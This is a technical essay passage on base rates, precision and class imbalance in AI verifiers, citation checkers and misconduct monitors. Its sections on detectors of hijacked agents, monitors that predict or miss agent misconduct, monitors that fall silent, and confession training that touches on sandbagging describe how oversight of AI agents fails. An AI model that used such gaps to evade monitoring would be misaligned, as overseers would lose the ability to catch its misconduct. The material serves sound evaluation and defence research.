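In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on factual questions, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They compared this with other rewards for abstaining. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of questions that the model answers using retrieved documents. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

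| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The model almost stopped abstaining when abstentions received the same reward as wrong answers. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions gave no training signal, because every response had the same reward. Groups that also contained a right answer made abstaining less likely. With a reward of 0, abstaining scored higher than a wrong answer, so groups without a right answer encouraged it, but it still scored lower than a right answer in groups that had one.

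The reward of 0 got the highest score partly because the score also counts abstentions as 0. A user who minds errors more might prefer the last row. A policy that always abstains would score exactly 0, which is higher than many of the reported scores. Without retrieved documents, all seven alternatives to TruthRL had negative average scores across four question sets for both models tested, while TruthRL averaged 5.7 and 10.5. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, even TruthRL scored below zero, with or without documents.

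R-Tuning, one of those alternatives, shows that supervised training can come close to constant abstention. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and answered only 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. A ranking by errors alone would still have put it first of the five methods compared, because it gave wrong answers only 6.4% of the time.

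Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to abstain on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, again with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
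| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions when it had to answer, so always answering would have earned it −0.06 on average. Qwen was right on 67.5% and would have earned 0.35. A reward of 0.3 for abstaining therefore made always abstaining far better than always answering for Granite, but slightly worse for Qwen. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

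On open-ended mathematics problems, the same Granite model learned either to always answer or to almost always abstain, depending on how training began. The original model abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training, the model never abstained and got 66% of the problems right. Jha and colleagues then started from a version that had first learned, from supervised examples, to say "I don't know" where the original model was wrong. After reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining, that version abstained on 96.1% of problems and earned about zero on average. The model that always answered would have earned 0.32 under the same rewards.

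Constant abstention was therefore not the best policy Granite could have learned on these problems. The supervised stage had probably damaged its ability to solve them, since even with a reward of −0.95 for abstaining, the model got only 25.2% of them right. From that starting point, abstaining earned more reward than answering.

A developer can also leave the solver unchanged and use a verifier to determine when to abstain. Yang and colleagues' system withholds an answer if the verifier's average score for it is below a chosen cutoff. Changing the cutoff requires no retraining, but a verifier that has learned to call every answer false would make the system abstain on every question.

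## Monitors and anomaly reports at real base rates

Most of the agent logs that a monitor reads in deployment are sound. The monitor's alerts usually go to a person, who mainly wants to know how likely each one is to be real. That likelihood is its precision, and a test with many flawed items is a poor measure of it.

### Bayes' rule and the alert queue

The precision formula given earlier is an application of Bayes' rule. It compares the share of items that are flawed and flagged with the share that are sound and flagged, which is easier to see as odds:

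odds that a flag is right = π / (1 − π) × catch rate / false alarm rate

Precision is the odds that a flag is correct, divided by one plus those odds. For the detector in the running example, the odds are 8/49 at a base rate of 2%, which gives a precision of 14%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds are 8/999, so precision is 0.8% and each correct flag comes with about 125 false alarms.

Reducing the detector's false alarms would improve its precision more than catching more flaws. At a base rate of 2%, catching every flaw would raise precision only to 17%, while halving false alarms would raise it to 25%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.08% for half the detector's flags to be right.

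Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this arithmetic on a detector meant to find US economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures for sudden price moves. They used official release dates to tell which detections were real.

| Dates scanned | Share with a real announcement | Detections | Detections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
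| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 18% |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% on the third. Bayes' rule gave 17.7%, but that calculation used the 66% catch rate measured on the third set itself. Using the 90% catch rate from the meeting dates would have given about 23%, still far closer to the third set's actual precision than 95.5%. The meeting dates contained no sound items, so a test on them could not have revealed the false alarm rate of about 36%.

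### Citation checkers

Some conferences now screen submissions for invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 references for testing the screening tools. The valid references came from a computer science bibliography. Most of the flawed ones were real records with altered details, and others were invented by language models or were fabricated references from published papers. About 54% of the 1,119 references in the main set were flawed. The table adds the precision that each checker's error rates imply.

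| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 54% flawed | Precision at 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 2.6% |
| Always-flag | 100% | 100% | 54% | 2.0% |

The figures at 2% are calculated, not counted from a real batch of submissions. For a paper with 49 real references and one invented one, GPT-5.1 would raise about 20 false alarms on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro two or three. Yet both have a Peirce's score of 0.43, because that score ignores the base rate and so doesn't distinguish them.

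Even 2% may be too high an estimate of the share of references that are fabricated. An audit of 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS machine learning conference found fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%). The share of fabricated references is probably much lower, since most references in an affected paper can be real. If 0.5% of references were fabricated, Opus 4.7's precision would be 2.9% and GPT-5.1's would be 1.0%.

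Several small open models flagged more than 95% of the entries. Their catch rates were very high, but at realistic base rates their precision was indistinguishable from the base rate.

Access to databases did not solve the problem. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the flawed references but wrongly flagged 48% of the sound ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues tested this rule on its own, using three databases and a simple title matcher. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it caught 84% of the flawed references but wrongly flagged 73% of the sound ones. Flagging only when all three lacked it caught 25% of the flawed references and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. At a base rate of 2%, requiring all three to lack the reference raises precision from about 2% to 9%, but misses three quarters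 of the flawed references.

A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based tool handled the clear cases and passed the rest to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they caught 99.0% of positives with a 3.7% false-alarm rate, which implies a precision of about 35% at a base rate of 2%. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark.

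The error rates can also shift, and Bayes' rule does not correct for that. On papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose to 76%. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate on the main set rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September, with the same model name and prompt. Its catch rate also rose, but its implied precision at a 2% base rate fell from about 18% to 11%.

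These checkers are worth using only if they prevent more harm than their false alarms cause. At a 2% base rate, GPT-5.1 raises about 24 false alarms per catch, so using it is better than not checking only if printing an invented reference does more harm than 24 false alarms. Each alarm is also an accusation against a named author, so Kim and colleagues want a person to review every flag.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

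An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in finished sessions. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share.

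Their main example is a logistic regression that uses the names of the tools an agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as session length. They trained it on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and set its cutoff to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On 831 test sessions with attacks and 825 without, the area under its ROC curve was 0.879. It caught 77% of the attacks and flagged 19% of the attack-free sessions. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% did, its precision would be 0.4%.

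The detector's precision also depended on the kind of sound session. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", sound sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the sound sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix matters as much as the attack rate, but this holds only for modest changes in the rate. Replacing all hard sessions with ordinary ones triples precision, as does raising the attack rate from about 1% to 3%. Raising the rate from 1% to 10%, the full range they studied, increases precision about eightfold.

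A detector that read the full text of each session raised no false alarms on the 825 sound sessions, but its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4%, the upper end of the 95% interval. At that rate, precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and about 15% if 0.1% are. The detector had also learned the templates used to generate the data. It flagged nothing on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs.

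AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, transferred better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of the sound ones, for a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. On AgentDrift, it flagged 31% of the sound sessions, and its precision would be 5.4%. Testing it on only one of these benchmarks would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its performance on the other.

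### Warnings before the act

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict misconduct. Its 1,000 action sequences come in pairs that share a task, and one sequence in each pair serves a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, so they may differ from how a real agent would prepare for misconduct.

The researchers evaluated precision at a base rate of 8%, which they took from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. They acknowledge that agents may misbehave at a different rate. At 8%, a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of the examples in each class has a precision of 44%.

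| Monitor | Misconduct missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |

None of the monitors met the paper's standard of a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. The standard would be harder to meet at a lower base rate. At 2%, the published figures imply a precision of about 11% for Gemma3-27B and 66% for Qwen3-30B without reasoning.

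Reasoning made Qwen3-30B raise fewer flags, but the flags were no more reliable. The most common faults in the Qwen3 models' reasoning were trusting formal procedures and judging each step in isolation.

On the balanced test, the small models Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B had an average F1 of 0.667, the same score a monitor gets by flagging every item when half are flawed. The larger gpt-oss-120B scored 0.455, although about nine in ten of its flags would be correct if 8% of items were flawed. Ranking by F1 would therefore put two models that probably flag everything ahead of one that flags less often but is informative.

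### How a monitor falls silent

The obvious remedy for a team that receives mostly false alerts is to raise the cutoff. The team sees and spends time on every false alarm, but it may never learn about a missed flaw because nobody investigates unflagged items. The feedback therefore resembles a training reward that gives too little weight to catching flaws.

Suppose the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for real events and one for everything else, and its operators want half their alerts to be real. At a base rate of 2%, they have to raise the cutoff until the catch rate falls from 80% to about 38%. At 0.1%, the catch rate falls to about 3%, so this reasonable requirement leaves them with something close to a never-flag policy.

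This account is an inference from incentives, but an experiment by Abbasi and colleagues shows how many attacks a monitor can miss when its number of alerts is fixed. A small neural network that read sequences of tool calls caught 68% of attacks on familiar tools. On unfamiliar tools, its false alarm rate rose to between 44% and 76% in three of five subject areas. The researchers then used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset the cutoff and restore the original number of alerts. At a 2% attack rate, the network then caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks, because the new cutoff did not improve its ranking of sessions.

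One safeguard is to minimise false alarms while keeping the catch rate above a set minimum. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at Pinterest use this approach to adjust the prompt of a language model that labels samples of content.

A monitor can also report nothing because its judge's scores don't affect the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also judged the conversations, and in a later set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125,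 but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. An operator who saw only the gate's record could not have told whether the scores were disconnected, the cutoff had been raised or the agent was flawless.

### People also miss rare things

Human reviewers can miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

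In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the normal workflow (about 30%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*) than in the single session. A dedicated reading session may also encourage closer attention, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

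Part of the effect is a shift in the cutoff for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people catch fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets on 10% and 50% of trials in 60 people, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

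The remedies for people resemble those for models. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, though rarity still influenced search more than reward did. Of seven other remedies described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets among real cases caught no more cancers than having two people read each case.

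Reviewers who miss rare flaws produce biased labels. If they miss 30% of the 20 flaws in the running example, they label 14 of the flawed items as flawed and the other 6 as sound. A monitor that caught all 20 would then appear to have raised 6 false alarms. Training on these labels also raises the threshold for flagging an item. An item with a true probability q of being flawed has only a 0.7q chance of being labelled flawed, so with equal rewards a judge maximizes its expected reward by flagging the item only when q exceeds about 71%, instead of 50%.

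The problem remains when people review only the monitor's alerts. The detector raises 114 alerts, of which 16 are real, so real flaws are still uncommon in the queue. If reviewers missed 30% of those real flaws, they would confirm about 11, and the combined catch rate would fall from 80% to 56%. The detector's apparent precision would fall from 14% to 10%, giving its operators another reason to raise the cutoff.

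### Models that report their own misconduct

Another way to detect misconduct is to ask the model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed and states whether it did. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

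OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reported an average false negative rate of 4.4%. In most fields, that would mean the share of violations that go unconfessed. But OpenAI defines it as the probability of "the model not complying with instructions and then not confessing to it", one of four possible outcomes for an answer. By that wording, 4.4% is a joint rate:

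joint rate = share of answers that misbehave × share of misbehaviour left unconfessed

The same joint rate can therefore describe very different models.

| Answers that misbehave | Misbehaviour left unconfessed | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 44% | 4.4% |
| 4.4% | 100% | 4.4% |

The model in the last row never confesses, but if it misbehaved in only 0.1% of its answers, its joint rate would still look impressively low, at 0.1%.

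OpenAI's model was probably much better than that, since the tests were designed to make misbehaviour common. In one experiment with a reward that was easy to cheat, the model's catch rate, meaning the share of non-compliant cases in which it confessed, ended up at nearly 100%.

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separates the cases where the bad behaviour occurred from those where it did not. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already seldom confessed in those cases. When the model had misbehaved, training made it significantly more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, where full admissions became less common. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not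 admit why.

Barak and colleagues want to add confession training to all of OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, which is possible because the method needs no labels. Violations may be much rarer there than in tests designed to provoke them. A model that always reported compliance would then usually be right, and training could correct it only in the few cases where a violation occurred.

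Confessions can also be false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was asked 40 questions about each of four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations or promoting itself. It admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of the answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without special training. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a violation, and the model confesses to 95% of those violations. If it also confesses after 2.5% of its violation-free answers, about 44% of its confessions would be true. If that rate is 17.5%, only about 10% would be.

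### Correcting an estimated base rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate how common a problem is. The raw flag rate is a poor estimate, because it includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out its misses. Solving Collot and colleagues' formula for the measured rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for diagnostic tests:

π = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

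For the running detector, this is (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 0.02. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges. It also recommends estimating the error rates from a calibration set of human-labelled items and reporting a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction is fragile when flaws are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the developer estimated the false alarm rate at 9% instead of 10%, the corrected base rate would be 3.4%. With an estimate of 12%, it would be −0.9%, which is impossible. Even if all the other numbers were exact, the developer would need about 44,000 labelled sound items to reduce the standard error of the estimated base rate to 0.2 percentage points.

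Small calibration sets can make corrected rates useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the calibration set had only three labelled examples of items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The denominator is Peirce's score, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can widen sharply as this score approaches zero. For a constant policy, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened with the coffee brand's quality gate, which would have flagged 0% of conversations whatever share of them had defects.

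At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use the correction only when the estimated false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violations. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the false alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the measured violations will be false. To find enough real violations, the system samples risky content more often and reweights the results by the known sampling probabilities, so that oversampling does not inflate the estimate.

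People tend to miss rare targets, so the human labels used for calibration can still contain misses. Pinterest checks its judge against the majority vote of three people. If each person independently missed 30% of the violations, the majority would still miss about 22%, and the correction would treat those violations as non-violating content.

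## Changing the training signal so that constant verdicts stop paying

A developer can make constant verdicts less rewarding by changing the items a model trains on, the reward for each verdict, or the way the loss combines the items. The developer can also leave training alone and change how the model's scores are converted into verdicts.

### Resampling to equal classes

If half the training items are flawed, a constant verdict is right half the time. The detector in the running example would then earn 0.85 per item and both constant policies 0.50, so the ordinary reward for a right verdict already favours the detector. Equal sampling ended the collapse of the True-or-False verifier that Yang, Guo and colleagues trained, and the one-to-one filter of Yang, Wang and colleagues works on the same principle.

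The drawback of equalising the number of sound and flawed items depends on the method. In the running example, discarding surplus sound items (undersampling) leaves only 40 of the 1,000 items. Repeating flawed items (oversampling) keeps all 1,000 but shows the model each of the 20 flawed items 49 times, so it may memorise them.

Oversampling has a poor record in supervised training of language models. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), it clearly helped most of the older methods, such as word embeddings, but brought little improvement to Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2. In *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), which fine-tuned small models on health-monitoring data, oversampling cut the accuracy of fatigue predictions from 63.2% to 0.7% for Qwen2-1.5B and from 49.1% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the rare classes, which repetition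 amplifies. Accuracy that close to zero might also mean that the models almost always gave the same rare answer. Every training batch contained only one label, which could encourage constant answers.

### Matched pairs

Even with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, a model can rely on a superficial difference between the classes, such as length. Matched pairs, in which each flawed item has a nearly identical sound counterpart, remove most such differences.

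*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses pairs of examples in which one version of the evidence supports a claim and another refutes it. Its 16,000 training examples are sampled as whole pairs, with 7,997 labeled true and 8,003 false. The paper also reports pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. A constant verdict gets half the examples right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. The project's software normally removes examples that repeat the same claim text, which would have broken up every pair and left 7,987 examples.

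Pairs can introduce their own shortcuts. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a model that looks for security flaws in code. When the only sound examples were repaired versions of flawed functions, the model could easily learn shortcuts, because a repair often adds just one line containing an assertion. The developers therefore added ordinary programs as sound examples.

They also saw the model drift toward answering "benign" and suspected that the reward was the cause. The model got the highest reward for a flag only if it also named the type of flaw, and naming the wrong type reduced the reward. Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code cannot fix a reward that is harder to earn for one verdict than for the other. *VULPO* (2025), which trains on such pairs, gives −1 for a wrong verdict on either version and rewards the explanation only when the verdict is right.

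PRISM's contrastive loss compares the two members of a pair directly. All these methods need such pairs, which are easy to produce for repaired bugs but much harder to produce for an agent's misconduct.

### Weighting the reward

If the developer cannot change the mix, weighting the rewards has the same effect. When a correct flag gets a reward of 1/(2π) and a correct pass gets 1/(2(1 − π)), the average reward equals balanced accuracy, so every constant policy receives 0.5. At a base rate π of 2%, the two rewards are 25 and 0.51. If the base rate changes during training, the weights have to change with it. Standard GRPO also cancels the weights when it divides by the standard deviation, so a developer who keeps the division should multiply the advantages by the class weights afterwards.

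Many developers use milder weights. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) trains a language model to sort what patients write into categories, some of them very rare. Its basic scheme multiplies an example's preference loss by 1/n, where n is the number of training examples in the example's rarest category. In practice it uses a smoother version known as the effective number of samples, in which

weight = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

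With β = 0.999, the weight ratio between classes of 20 and 980 items falls from 49 to about 32. This is still well within the range of 6.125 to 220.5 in which the example detector scores higher than either constant answer.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, added a bonus to an existing reward instead. Their thinking-supervised reward model reads answers written for a Chinese search engine. For each sentence it judges whether the supporting documents back it up, explains its reasoning, and then says whether the sentence is correct. Of the 93,322 sentences in their data, 86.86% were correct. The basic reward was

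reward = correctness verdict right + 0.5 × faithfulness verdict right

They also added a reward for recognising an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one, but did not state the size of either. The F1 score on incorrect sentences rose during reinforcement learning with these additions and fell steadily without them. Only the version with both beat the supervised model on both of the paper's main measures.

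The gain was small, from 0.338 to 0.345. The published scores imply that the model caught about 30% of the flawed sentences in the test set and wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound ones. Compared with the supervised model, it caught about ten more of the 1,123 flawed sentences and raised about 13 more false alarms. Reinforcement learning took about 24 hours on 128 GPUs. The bonus stopped the decline, but the model still misses about 70% of errors and needs more than a better reward. Its accuracy of 86.3% is also below the 87.9% that a model would get by calling every test sentence correct.

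### Balanced accuracy as the reward

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes balanced accuracy in the reward. The researchers trained a model to write a test for a reported software bug, and another model then uses that test while repairing the code. A good test fails on the buggy program and passes on a correct repair. During training, they ran each test on the buggy program, the reference repair and up to eight other attempted repairs that they already knew to be correct or incorrect.

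| Result of the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
| Passes the buggy program or fails the reference repair | 0 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy on the other repairs below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose one of eight attempted repairs is correct. An overly strict test that accepts the reference repair but rejects all eight attempts is right on 87.5% of the attempts, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, so it receives a reward of 0.2. If all the attempts belong to one class, the paper's convention caps balanced accuracy at 0.5, and even a perfect test receives 0.2. This denies some good tests the top reward, but it also prevents an unbalanced set of repairs from producing an undeserved one.

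The share of tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference repair rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after supervised training and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The better tests also helped a repair model, which solved 61.2% of the problems without tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained model and 64.1% with tests from the trained one.

Balanced accuracy may deserve little of the credit. The buggy program and its reference repair already form a matched pair, so a test that always passes or always fails earns no reward even before balanced accuracy enters the calculation. Tao and colleagues did not train a version without the balanced-accuracy term. Their reward also requires up to ten program runs per test and attempted repairs with known labels.

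### Averaging the loss within each class

One class can have more influence on training even when a batch has equal numbers of flawed and sound items, because GRPO gets no training signal from an item when all critiques of that item reach the same verdict. If 40 sound items and only five flawed ones receive mixed verdicts, the sound items supply most of the update, even if the batch began with equal numbers of each.

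Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, therefore average the loss within each class before combining the classes:

loss = ½ × (average loss on sound items + average loss on flawed items)

Only critiques with a non-zero loss count toward each average. In the example, each flawed item then has eight times the influence of a sound one.

The paper also rescales the advantages to counter another bias. Critics tend to pass solutions that resemble their own writing, as measured by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Tian and colleagues multiply each critique's advantage by

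weight = perplexity / average perplexity, if the critique passes the solution

weight = average perplexity / perplexity, if it flags the solution

Each average covers critiques that give the same verdict on items of the same class, so a critique that passes an unfamiliar solution or flags a familiar one has more influence on the model.

They trained on 5,760 solutions, half of them right and half wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, averaged over three balanced test sets.

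| Training | False pass rate | False alarm rate | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 18.1% | 0.29 |
| Supervised | 28.9% | 33.1% | 0.38 |
| Standard GRPO | 7.6% | 42.9% | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO (no division by the standard deviation) | 8.0% | 37.7% | 0.54 |
| Both changes | 11.6% | 28.8% | 0.60 |

Standard GRPO turned a lenient critic into a harsh one, although the data were balanced. The reward may have contributed. A correct pass scored 0.8, while a correct flag scored 0.6 plus up to 1 for locating the first error, so a critic that located errors well could score up to twice as much for a correct flag as for a correct pass. But standard GRPO removes most such differences between items, and it shifted two of the three models tested further toward flagging than Dr. GRPO did. The reward is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

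When the researchers kept the class averages but removed the perplexity weights, the two error rates moved closer together but accuracy fell considerably. Averaging by class seems mainly to have changed how readily the critic flagged solutions, while the perplexity weights helped it distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Compared with standard GRPO, the full method also raised accuracy from 75.6% to 77.9% for a Llama model, but only from 68.4% to 68.8% for Mistral. These results may slightly overstate every method's performance, because the researchers used scores on the same benchmarks to choose which saved copy of each model to report.

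### Losses from image classification

Supervised judges can use older remedies for imbalance. Focal loss, introduced in 2017 for finding objects in images, reduces the influence of items the model already gets right:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Focal loss multiplies each item's ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label and γ is usually 2. With γ = 2, an item with p = 0.98 keeps 0.04% of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.02 keeps 96%. This stops hundreds of sound items that are easy to classify from outweighing a few flawed ones.

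Focal loss distorts the predicted probabilities without removing the incentive for a constant verdict. At a base rate of 2%, a model with no information about the items minimises this loss by predicting a probability of about 19% for every item. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it still flags nothing.

Logit adjustment, proposed in 2020, builds the base rate π into training. The model produces a score s, and the loss treats s + log(π/(1 − π)) as the log-odds that the item is flawed. Because the added term accounts for rarity, s only has to represent the evidence from the item. After training, the developer drops the term and flags items with s above zero, which is equivalent to flagging items with more than a 2% probability of being flawed. In the running example, s would be about 2.1 for the 114 items the detector flags and −1.5 for the rest.

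*A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) uses the g-mean as a loss to predict which employees will be absent:

loss = −½ × log(catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

Both rates are averages of the model's probabilities, so the loss has a gradient. The pull from each flawed item is 1/(2 × number of flawed items × catch rate), which grows as the catch rate approaches zero. The paper calls this self-correcting. Ordinary cross-entropy averaged within each class has the same property, and gives exactly the same pull when all the flawed items have equal probabilities. Unlike reinforcement learning on verdicts, both losses keep correcting the model when flags become rare.

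### Correcting the scores after training

Balanced training makes a model's probabilities too high for a world in which flaws are rare. If the model trained on equal classes, the correction is

true odds = reported odds × π / (1 − π)

A reported probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. With balanced training data and an actual base rate of 2%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 0.16. If the training data isn't balanced, the developer also divides by the odds of a flaw in that data.

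The correction preserves the order of the items, so it cannot improve a detector's ability to tell them apart. The cutoff also has to change from 0.5 to 1/(1 + w), as before, because at 0.5 the detector would again almost never flag anything.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much resampling distorts predicted probabilities, using five datasets and two kinds of decision-tree model. Undersampling raised calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.052 to 0.186, while oversampling raised it to 0.064. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395.

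Liu attributes this extreme result mainly to the training set of only about 50 cases, because another model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly. But that sample has the same artificial base rate as the undersampled one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the base rate. A model that had learned only the balanced base rate would predict a 50% probability for cases that occur 1.4% of the time, an error of 0.49.

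The formula failed after SMOTE, a method that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. The calibration error was 0.090 before the formula was applied and 0.096 after. Fitting a new map from scores to probabilities on labelled data reduced it to 0.026. The formula probably failed because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how common they are. Liu's paper cites earlier work for the formula's success after undersampling and doesn't test that case itself.

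Other evidence from 2026 favours caution about resampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a study of ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, in which resampling did not systematically improve models' ability to tell cases apart and consistently worsened their calibration. None of the 71 empirical SMOTE studies the review collected measured calibration. The review also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the poor calibration that resampling caused.

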